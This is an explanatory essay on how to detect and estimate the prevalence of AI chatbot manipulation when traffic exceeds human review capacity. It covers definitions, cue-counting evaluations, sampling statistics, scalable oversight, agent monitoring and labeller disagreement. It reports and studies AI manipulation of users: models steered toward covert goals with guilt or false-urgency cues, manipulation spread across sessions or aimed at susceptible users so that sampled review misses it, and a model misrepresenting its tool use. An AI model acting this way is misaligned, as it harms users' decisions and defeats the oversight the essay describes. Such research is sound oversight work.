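# Detecting manipulation by AI systems when there is more to evaluate than people can read

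## What is the problem, and what counts as manipulation?

Detecting manipulation by AI systems means finding cases where a system influences a person by bypassing their capacity to reason. These systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to produce text, which companies offer to the public as chatbots. Chatbots produce far more conversation than people could read, so detection also involves estimating how common manipulation is.

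A company's chatbot might hold ten million conversations a day. In nearly all of them, it drafts letters, explains tax forms or fixes code. In a few, it frightens someone into buying something or shames them out of a decision they had good reasons for. If ten people are assigned to find and count such conversations, and each reads a hundred of the chatbot's conversations a day, together they read one in ten thousand.

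Real companies handle more traffic than this imaginary one. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, over 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 29,000 a second, according to the United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. On 31 July 2026 OpenAI's chief financial officer wrote that its models reach more than 1 billion active users, as reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit*. Researchers can already describe some of this traffic. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted messages by topic and found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing account for nearly 80% of conversations. Topics are usually clear from the words themselves, but manipulation may not be, and people who study it disagree about where it begins.

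### Manipulation and its neighbours

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tests its models for manipulation, so its researchers need a definition they can apply. Their paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence meant to change what a person believes or does. It defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, either by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting the facts.

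Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to move his savings into a riskier fund. If the chatbot sets out the fund's past returns, fees and worst year, and says which option it favours and why, that is rational persuasion, because he can check the reasons and they persuade him only if they hold up. If it tells him that a father who loved his children would not still be hesitating, that is manipulation. Inventing a midnight deadline is also manipulation, but it plants a false belief as well. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. Coercion forcibly narrows his choices, for example by locking him out of his account until he agrees. A nudge only rearranges them, for example by ticking the risky fund's box in advance.

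The definition comes from earlier work at the same laboratory. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) call an output manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what someone does, believes or prefers, does so by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making in the process. Because these effects need only be likely, the remark about loving fathers counts even if the man laughs at it. An accurate statement can also be manipulative. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and tells them about real recent crashes.

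El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw in practice. A fitness coach may cite sound evidence for exercise while shaming the client's body, and a reviewer who can apply only one label has to decide which one fits the whole message.

Other definitions focus on whether the influence is hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective that the user cannot see. Carroll and colleagues lean the same way. They call influence persuasion if people know about it and agree to it, and coercion if people know about it and do not agree. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but argues against tying the two too closely, because the proxy sometimes fails.

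The choice of definition affects how many cases reviewers count as manipulation. The remark about loving fathers is not hidden, and the man may understand exactly how it influences him and still feel its effect. A reviewer using the Google DeepMind definition can flag the remark from the words alone, but one using the hidden-objective definition first has to find out whether the chatbot had an undisclosed aim, such as following an instruction from the fund's seller.

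### Harm in the process, harm in the outcome

Manipulation, as Google DeepMind defines it, always fails to respect the person's ability to deliberate, which Akbulut and colleagues call process harm. It may also lead to outcome harm, but only if it changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against their interests. The man suffers only process harm if he ignores the remark, but he suffers both kinds if he moves his savings and loses them. The distinction matters legally because Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

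Each kind of harm has its own measure. Process harm is measured by propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative techniques. Akbulut and colleagues look for eight of these, which they call cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They calculate propensity as the share of replies that contain at least one cue. They measured it both when the model was told to use the cues and when it was given only a covert goal to argue for, since a model that can manipulate on request may rarely do so otherwise.

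The share of conversations that contain a cue can be much higher than the share of replies that do. If one reply in a hundred contains a cue, and cues fall at random, about 18% of conversations with twenty replies contain at least one. The ten reviewers have to report prevalence, the share of conversations in which manipulation occurs, so they cannot quote the propensity figure, which is measured per reply.

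Efficacy, the measure for outcome harm, is how far a model's influence changes what people believe or do. Measuring it requires an experiment, because counting replies cannot show whether anyone was influenced. In the Google DeepMind studies, 10,101 people rated a belief or preference from 0 to 100, then either talked with the model for at least five exchanges or read a set of cards with one-sided information, and then gave a second rating. Afterwards they could act on their view, for instance by giving up part of a bonus payment. Efficacy is the difference in results between the two groups. Akbulut and colleagues call it *persuasive* efficacy because a conversation may contain honest arguments as well as manipulative cues, and the measure does not separate their effects. It is also a mild proxy for outcome harm, since an ethical experiment cannot cause serious harm. They found that propensity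 does not consistently predict efficacy, so both need to be measured.

### What a transcript can show

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They do not give a final definition, because each of these is hard to define precisely, but the list can still help us ask what the ten reviewers could learn from a transcript, the full record of one conversation.

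A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so raises its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues represent this with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and the nodes are the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward that training maximises. If a path leads from a decision to the reward through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to control that state of mind. For example, a recommender system rewarded for engagement has an incentive to make users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to keep engaged. A transcript does not show this incentive, which comes from how developers trained the system. Finding the incentive also does not establish that the system manipulates people, because it may never learn to act on it.

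A system has intent, in their sense, if an observer can understand its behaviour as the product of reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. This makes no claim about the system's inner life. The definition is meant to distinguish a systematic pattern of manipulation from a stray manipulative sentence. The tests that researchers have proposed need more than a transcript. Some need access to the system's own model of the world and to its incentives, while another changes the effects of the system's actions and checks whether its behaviour adapts. A large collection of transcripts is somewhat more useful than a single one, because pressure that appears whenever a sale is possible is hard to attribute to chance.

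Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. A transcript shows what the chatbot disclosed, but not what the person noticed. Asking them is of limited help, because people misunderstand how these systems work and the question itself can prompt a yes. Harm is even harder to observe. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. It may take years to tell that from the man's savings. Even then, somebody has to judge which changes in a person are for the worse, and outside simple cases people will contest that judgement politically.

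A transcript shows the techniques used, such as appeals to guilt, invented deadlines and promises nobody can keep. Google DeepMind counts cues of this kind. Its definition of manipulation includes deliberateness, but the count does not test for it and probably could not from text alone.

### Labels

A label is one recorded judgement on one output, such as a reviewer marking the remark about loving fathers "manipulative". Researchers can use labels to measure a model. Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 annotations from crowd-workers on 499 model replies, and more from experts and their own team. They used these to check a judge model, which is a language model instructed to label transcripts in place of a person. The judge model then rated every reply in the public-policy conversations.

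The other use is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a chatbot's replies, and developers train a second model to predict those judgements. They then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well with the second model. A wrong label that distorts a measurement can be corrected by recounting, but one used in training becomes part of what the chatbot learns. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system trained this way probably has an incentive to win the labellers' approval by any means that works, including manipulation.

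Supervision can fall short because labels are too few, too late, or wrong. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2024) calls the first problem low throughput, meaning that a fixed budget does not buy enough labels of a given quality. He calls the second high latency, meaning that the labels arrive too late to be used. A verdict on the savings conversation that comes two weeks later still improves the count, but it does not help the man if he has already moved the money.

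Wrong labels are a separate problem. Random errors cancel out over many labels because they go in both directions, but systematic errors go mostly in one direction, so they remain however many labels the team collects. For example, reviewers might keep passing manipulative replies because they find them charming.

### Too many to judge, or too hard?

Ten million short exchanges are too many for people to review, even if a sensible adult could assess each one in two minutes. A single reply about drug doses can be too hard to judge if the reviewer doesn't know enough pharmacology to tell a fair account of the evidence from a slanted one. More or faster readers can handle the volume, but they won't help with the drug doses if they lack the same knowledge. Some conversations present both problems. El-Sayed and colleagues note that in prolonged exchanges persuasion can proceed in small steps that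 go unnoticed, so a reviewer would have to read for a long time and also know what to look for.

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for both difficulties, and its meaning has shifted from one towards the other. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used it for the problem that thorough evaluation takes too long to do often. Its main example is a robot that cleans an office. The right test of the robot's work would be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so developers rely on signs that are easier to check, such as whether the user seems pleased or whether there is dirt on the floor. A robot that learns from these signs may hide the mess under the rug. The paper proposes stretching a "limited oversight budget" by combining rare, thorough evaluations with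 frequent, rough ones, and by having the system learn when the rough ones are reliable. The problem can arise even if the robot is no cleverer than its owner. A later passage, on letting systems experiment safely, adds that a system may take too many actions for people to check, or act too fast. These are problems of throughput and latency, though the paper doesn't use those terms.

Six years later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". This definition replaces the expense of supervision with its difficulty. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of the behaviour. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits the 2016 paper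 with the question of how to supervise systems whose capabilities may exceed the evaluator's, but that paper's section on oversight describes a different problem.

Shlegeris's post is an argument for putting cost back at the centre. In the case he thinks most important, an AI system takes many actions, and people would eventually understand any one of them if they spent long enough on it, but they cannot afford that time for each. Methods of oversight are then worth having because they buy the same quality of judgement for less human labour. Whoever has to check a great many actions must set a budget per action, and that budget decides how subtle a problem the checkers can catch. Shlegeris grants that for arbitrarily subtle actions the distinction disappears: if a check would cost more than the whole project, it makes no difference whether people could in principle carry it out. But he expects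 much of the risk from AI to come from early powerful systems that are not much smarter than people. It seems implausible to him that a dangerous action by one of those would get past a check that used the entire project's budget, and very plausible that it would get past the check that one action's share of the money pays for. (He also raises the possibility that developers will come to want fewer and much more expensive labels.)

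"Understanding" is a weaker requirement here than it might seem. In an example from the discussion below the post, an AI system submits a change to a codebase. The reviewer needs to know how good the change is and whether it does harm, but not what the best possible change would be.

In software, at least, AI output seems to be becoming too much to read before it becomes too hard to understand. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and argue that this volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight well before the code becomes too hard for experts to follow. They know of no literature on scaling *human* oversight to that volume.

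Shlegeris's argument applies only partly to manipulation. It applies fairly well to the eight cues, because most adults could probably recognise an appeal to guilt if they had time to read the conversation, but there are ten million conversations. However, his argument also depends on reviewers reaching a sound verdict if they spend enough time on an action. With manipulation, some of the evidence is not in the transcript, careful readers may still disagree about the fitness coach, and a reply that would have manipulated the user may also manipulate a reviewer who has spent an hour with it.

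## How much would people have to read?

We assume for now that the ten reviewers recognise every manipulative conversation they read. How much they have to read depends on what they want to know. A single case is enough to establish that the chatbot manipulates people at all, and it gives the developers an example to study. To estimate how common manipulation is, the reviewers need many cases. To find every case, for instance to warn the people affected, they would have to read everything.

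In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a judge model on 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. They found a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality in 0.076% of the conversations, or about one in 1,300. The chatbot often just agreed with what people already believed, so this isn't quite manipulation. But the problem is related and similarly rare, so its measured rate can serve as an example for estimating how much people would have to read.

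### One case, a rate, or every case

If a share p of all conversations is manipulative and the reviewers draw n at random, the chance that they see no manipulative conversation is (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.076%, there is a 47% chance that the 1,000 transcripts they can read in a day include none. To reduce that chance to 5%, the ten reviewers would have to read about 3,940 transcripts, which would take four days.

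Usually the reviewers don't know p and want to estimate it from a clean sample. Surgeons have the same problem when they have done an operation many times without a disaster. For them, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the "rule of three": after n cases without the event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. The rule follows from the formula above. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After a first day of 1,000 clean transcripts, then, the reviewers can put the rate below 0.3%. For a chatbot with ten million conversations a day, that still allows up to 30,000 manipulative ones.

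Even this bound assumes that reviewers recognise every manipulative conversation they read. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who reads that a trial found no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. If reviewers miss half of the manipulative conversations they read, they need to read about 7,880 transcripts for the same 95% chance of noticing one, and finding none in n transcripts supports a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n.

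Machines can read far larger samples than people can, but they also miss failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes the last reply, has an unreleased model write a new one, and has a judge model label the result. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations, which would take people 108,000 hours to read at five minutes each. They point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula, the simulation would miss it about 90% of the time. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical limit of the company's experiments at one in 200,000 messages. People were sending ChatGPT 2.5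 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so a behaviour at that limit would occur 12,500 times a day.

If the reviewers find one case in their 3,940 transcripts, that result is compatible with a prevalence anywhere from about one in 156,000 to one in 700. A useful estimate needs a smaller margin of error. For an estimated share p from n transcripts, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), so reducing it to a fifth of p requires n to be about 96/p. The reviewers would therefore need to collect around 96 cases however rare the behaviour is, and the rarer it is, the more transcripts they would have to read to find each one. At a prevalence of 0.076%, they would need about 126,000 transcripts. If each takes five minutes to read (an assumption, and a short time for a long conversation), that is 10,500 hours, or half a year's work for the ten reviewers. Reducing the margin to a tenth of p would require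 four times as many transcripts.

Half a year is an awkwardly long time to spend measuring a rate of misbehaviour, because the rate can change in the meantime. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more within one model's time in service than between that model and the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. A large sample also doesn't help if it doesn't represent real use. OpenAI reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. But for one behaviour, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the simulation and the real service, which more transcripts would not have removed.

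Sampling cannot find every case, because a sample contains only a proportional share of them. Sharma and colleagues estimate that, at the rate they found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 severe cases daily. They consider that volume of conversations conservative. A sample of 126,000 transcripts, enough for a decent estimate of the rate, would contain about 96 of those cases. To find the rest, people would have to spend 8.3 million hours reading each day's traffic, which would take about a million readers working eight hours a day, seven days a week.

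ChatGPT has a billion active users, so 100 million conversations a day is believable. Companies also run agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks themselves by operating software, and these add to the volume. Williams and colleagues used roughly 120,000 runs of coding agents in one of their experiments, all from a subset of OpenAI employees' own use. A person could not check a typical run in five minutes, because according to Williams and colleagues it can involve hundreds of tool calls (steps where the agent executes a command, edits a file or sends a request).

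### Cases that cluster

The rate so far has been per conversation, so 76 manipulative conversations in 100,000 could mean that 76 people had one each or that four people had 19 each. Having 19 is probably much worse for a person than having one. Such clusters are plausible because a chatbot can learn in training to manipulate only users who are susceptible to it.

Clustering does not change the chance that a random sample of conversations includes a case, but the sample is also very unlikely to reveal the clustering. The ten reviewers read one conversation in ten thousand, so the chance that they pick two or more of a given person's nineteen is less than one in 500,000. They would report the right prevalence without knowing that the cases all involved the same four people.

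Reviewers could instead pick people at random and read everything each of them wrote and received, but they would learn less from each transcript. If everybody has twenty conversations, and a given person's conversations are either all manipulative or all harmless, reading all twenty of one person's transcripts reveals no more than reading one. For a 95% chance of seeing a case, the reviewers now need 3,940 people, and so 78,800 transcripts. In general, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ to give an equally precise estimate, where m is the number of conversations per person and ρ, usually between 0 and 1, is how strongly one person's conversations resemble each other.

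Influence that builds up over several sessions is even harder to detect. Suppose the chatbot praises the man with the savings for his feel for money on Monday, remarks on Wednesday that his wife has always been the timid one, and brings up the riskier fund on Friday. A reviewer who draws any one of these transcripts may find nothing to flag. If no single transcript shows the manipulation, p is zero for the reviewers, and their chance of missing it, (1 − p)^n, stays at 1 however many transcripts they read.

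Some evidence of harm never appears in any transcript. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who comes back and expresses regret, but privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations. They note that someone may act on the chatbot's guidance, regret it later and never return to say so, and they consider their figures for actual harm a likely lower bound.

### Reading where the cases are

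Reviewers can read much less if they know roughly where to look. In stratified sampling, they divide the conversations into groups, read a larger share of the groups where they expect manipulation, and weight each group's rate by its share of the traffic so that the extra reading does not inflate the overall rate.

Groups of conversations can differ a lot. Sharma and colleagues use "disempowerment" to mean distorted beliefs, and judgements and actions that don't reflect the person's own values. Counting both moderate and severe cases, they found a potential for disempowerment in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software development. Software development made up around 40% of all conversations, so people reading a purely random sample would spend much of their time on it.

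Suppose that a tenth of all conversations concern personal matters and that these contain 80% of the cases, with the overall rate still at 0.076%. The rate among personal conversations is then about 0.6%, and reviewers who read only those have a 95% chance of seeing a case after about 490 transcripts instead of 3,940. The saving is smaller for estimating the overall prevalence to within a fifth. That takes about 63,000 transcripts when reviewers divide their reading between the two groups as efficiently as possible, half of what simple random sampling needs. About 38,000 of those have to come from the other nine-tenths of conversations, where cases are very rare but reviewers still have to estimate the rate.

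If reviewers skip that part, the estimate rests on the assumption that they already know where manipulation happens, and a chatbot that pressured people while helping them with their tax software would go unnoticed. Williams and colleagues suggest the same approach for failures too rare for their simulation. They would skew the sample towards conversations that are more likely to produce those failures, then correct for the skew. They add that this would not be enough if a new model's abilities create risks that old conversations don't bring out. Stratifying by person would help with clustering, but a company can only do that if it links each person's conversations, and there are good privacy reasons not to.

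### Forecasting from a small test

Another way to reduce the reading is to run a small test and extrapolate from it. An ordinary test records only whether each reply showed the behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how likely each query was to produce a harmful reply. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a harmless reply 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. The chance that a given query gets a harmful reply is called its elicitation probability. If the queries in use have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the earlier formula with a separate p for each query.

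Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a small test will probably not include the worst queries that millions of users would eventually send. So the researchers estimate how fast the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), take the ten highest scores in the test, and fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They then extend the line to make a forecast for a larger number of queries. They expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns, and in one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the line is approximately straight.

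If the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On this model, it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, to 2.7 for the worst query in ten thousand (a probability of about one in 460) and 1.8 for the worst in a hundred thousand (about one in 60). A test of a thousand queries with one reply each would almost certainly have found no manipulation.

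In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used small subsets of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so the other forecasts must have been far off. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of only the top ten.

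Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries people will send after release. They did not study what happens if users change their habits or adversaries adapt. They tested the method over at most three orders of magnitude, and a deployment of billions of queries would require extrapolating further than they could check.

Manipulation is also harder to detect automatically, because no keyword identifies it. In most of the experiments on dangerous substances, the researchers could calculate the probability of particular harmful words directly from the model. In the rest, they had a program search the replies for a keyword, such as "bleach" in instructions for chlorine gas. To estimate elicitation probabilities for manipulation, someone would have to label many replies to each query. Labelling a hundred replies to each of a thousand queries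 would require 100,000 labels, nearly as many as the direct estimate of prevalence needs. Labellers could reduce this work somewhat by stopping early on queries that clearly won't reach the top ten.

Newer methods reduce the number of replies further, but have their own limits. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes making an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, sampling from that version, and correcting for the difference. With 500 samples, the researchers can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. Direct sampling would take 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. However, each estimate covers only a single query. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, work towards the rare event in stages. They keep the prompts that produced the most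 severe replies, vary them to get a new batch with replies at least as severe, and repeat, then multiply the probabilities of the stages together. As few as 200 evaluations can be enough. They measured overlong and repetitive answers, which a program can score, and they caution that their probabilities apply to artificially generated prompts and do not estimate how common these behaviours are in deployment.

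### Labels that arrive too late

None of these savings makes a label arrive sooner. Even a short delay can make a correct label useless, because the agent may have already sent the payment or deleted the files. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) warns that without a person in the loop, agents may take several consequential actions in quick succession. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a March 2026 case in which an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. It also reports that, among the tools agents use, the share that can act directly, by editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

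If a person must approve each action before the agent takes it, slow reviews can make the agent substantially less efficient, as Shlegeris notes in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*. For a run with two hundred tool calls, one-minute reviews would add more than three hours.

So in practice software has to do most of the monitoring. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that brings together companies and researchers, recommends automated systems that follow an agent as it works, flag anomalies, and either stop it or call in a person. It warns that such monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents. That cost can come down. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic cut the extra computation for one of its real-time filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on the small share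 that the light check flags. People still have to judge the cases that the software refers to them. When a bank's agent turns down a customer and the monitor raises an alert, a reviewer has to decide whether the agent's decision was defensible or discriminatory, which takes time and knowledge of banking.

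## How well do people recognise manipulation when they read it?

So far we have assumed that the ten reviewers recognise every manipulative conversation they read and never flag a harmless one. Real reviewers make both kinds of mistake, and when manipulation is rare, false flags distort the count more than missed cases do. Suppose the reviewers catch 90% of manipulative conversations and flag 1% of harmless ones. At a prevalence of 0.076%, their 1,000 transcripts a day would produce about ten false flags and, on average, 0.7 correct ones. They would report a rate of about 1.1%, fourteen times the true rate, and only one flag in sixteen would be correct.

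To measure error rates like these, researchers need correct answers to compare the labels with. For manipulation, the only available answer is often another person's judgement, so researchers instead report how much readers agree with each other.

### How far readers agree

In *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 17 college students to look for manipulation in film dialogues. Manipulation is rare even in films, so the researchers chose dialogues that contained typical phrases, such as "you are too sensitive", or that a classifier had flagged. Three students read each dialogue, said whether it contained manipulation, and named the techniques. After a quality check, 4,000 dialogues remained.

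All three students gave the same answer for 2,915 of these, or 73%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the students answered yes about two-thirds of the time, and people who say yes that often will frequently agree by chance. A statistic called Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement between pairs of readers, Pₒ, with the agreement Pₑ that they would reach by answering at random with the same share of yeses:

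κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

All three pairs of readers agree in a unanimous dialogue and only one pair agrees in a split one, so the observed agreement, Pₒ, is 0.729 + 0.271/3, or about 0.82. With 66% yeses, the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is 0.66² + 0.34², or about 0.55. These give a kappa of 0.596, which Wang and colleagues report and describe as moderate. It means the students' agreement was about 60% of the way from chance to perfect.

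The students agreed less about which manipulation techniques were used. Each could name up to three techniques per dialogue. All three students considered 2,016 dialogues manipulative, but in 268 of these no two students named the same technique.

Readers agree much less once the easy cases are removed. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind found this while checking the judge model they use to count cues. The model got 94.8% right on a set of clear examples labelled by professors who study manipulation and influence. The researchers then built a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the model had flagged, using up to 100 for each cue. This set had many borderline cases and no obviously harmless ones. Two people labelled each reply, and the judge model's accuracy against their labels fell to 57.3%.

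The researchers also gave a small sample of the harder set to experts. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was −0.046 between the experts and the laypeople, so they agreed no more than if they had labelled at random. It was 0.15 between the experts and the judge model. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge model has therefore captured a more stable, if conservative, picture of the cues. That seems generous to me, because a coefficient of 0.15 from a small sample can't support much, and leaving out the clear cases lowers any such coefficient. The figures are more informative about the human labellers. If one team checked its judge model against lay labels and another used expert labels, the two sets of labels would be almost unrelated on borderline replies.

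### Careless readers or a disputed concept?

Readers may disagree because some of them are careless. Their mistakes are then largely random, and a majority vote will remove many of them. But readers may also disagree because they have different ideas of what counts as manipulation, and then even careful readers will keep disagreeing, however long they take.

The labels for the film dialogues suggest that the students disagreed mostly about where manipulation begins. Every student agreed with the others at least 70% of the time on average, so there was no obviously unreliable student whose labels the researchers could discard. More confident students did not agree with the others more often (the correlation was slightly negative, but with 17 people that could easily be chance). Wang and colleagues suggest that some students set a higher threshold for manipulation than others.

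The share of the 4,000 dialogues that counts as manipulative depends heavily on how many of the three readers must say so. It is 50% if all three must, 70% if two are enough, and 78% if one is enough. A company that publishes a single rate has chosen one of these rules, even if it doesn't say which.

Written definitions conflict, so they do not settle the matter either. *MentalManip* lists "persuasion or seduction" as a manipulation technique, covering charm, emotional appeals and even logical reasoning if the speaker uses them to lower someone's defences. A reader who has learned this scheme might flag the chatbot's reply when it sets out the fund's returns and fees and recommends it, though the reply should pass under Google DeepMind's scheme.

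The ten reviewers could find out whether they disagree because of carelessness or different thresholds by labelling some transcripts again a few weeks later. Careless reviewers will contradict themselves, while reviewers with strict thresholds will mostly repeat their earlier labels. If thresholds are the problem, a majority vote only shows where most of these ten people set the threshold, and ten others might set it elsewhere.

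### Telling lies from truth

Of all kinds of manipulation, deception is the one for which a correct answer is easiest to establish, because a claim such as "the fund closes at midnight" is either true or false. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments in which they know who is lying. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (2011) describes the typical experiment, in which some participants are filmed lying or telling the truth about their attitudes or something they have witnessed, and others judge whether to believe them.

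*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents, with 24,483 judges. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the true statements.

Choosing better judges does not seem to help. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that a later analysis by the same two psychologists found that individual scores cluster near 54% and that experienced judges do no better than inexperienced ones. The best individual score was about 75%, no higher than would be expected by chance from the luckiest of so many guessers.

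*Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* examines two explanations for why people are so bad at detecting lies: they rely on the wrong signs, or there are few valid signs to rely on. People do, for example, strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent. If wrong signs are the main problem, training could correct them, but if valid signs are scarce, even a well-trained judge has little evidence to use.

The 54% is not an estimate of how well people would review transcripts, because the judges had to decide in real time and without aids, whereas a reviewer can reread a conversation and look up the fund's terms. A transcript also has no face or voice to mislead the reviewer. But the result is a good reason to have reviewers check a chatbot's claims rather than judge it by how honest it sounds. Checking takes longer than the five minutes per transcript we allowed earlier.

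### Do more cues mean more influence?

Even if reviewers agreed perfectly about cues, their count would measure only propensity. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether such a count also indicates how much a chatbot influences people. They ran nine studies with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

About a third of the 10,101 participants were assigned to each of three conditions. Under explicit steering, the model had standing instructions to pursue a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and to use manipulative cues. Under non-explicit steering, it had instructions to pursue the covert goal without inventing facts or deceiving the participant, and was not asked to use cues. The remaining participants read the one-sided cards instead.

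In the policy studies, participants gave their opinion on a question such as whether police should use live facial recognition. Afterwards they could sign a petition and donate some of their $3 bonus (or a local equivalent) to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small extra bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects. They could ask to consult a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. At the end, the researchers explained that the funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious.

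A belief counted as strengthened if the participant began at the midpoint or on the side that the chatbot or cards argued for, and then moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. A belief counted as flipped if the participant began on the other side and crossed the midpoint.

The results are odds ratios. In the finance studies, 316 participants under explicit steering strengthened their belief and 328 did not, so the odds were 0.96. With the cards, the odds were 99 to 489, or 0.20. Dividing 0.96 by 0.20 gives an odds ratio of about 4.8. A ratio of 1 would mean the chatbot did no better than the cards. In each cell below, the first figure is for explicit steering and the second for non-explicit steering. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval includes 1.

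| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04* / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79* |
| Petition signed or adviser requested | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20* / 1.16* | 1.07* / 1.05* |
| Money committed | 1.25* / 1.25* | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16* / 1.02* |

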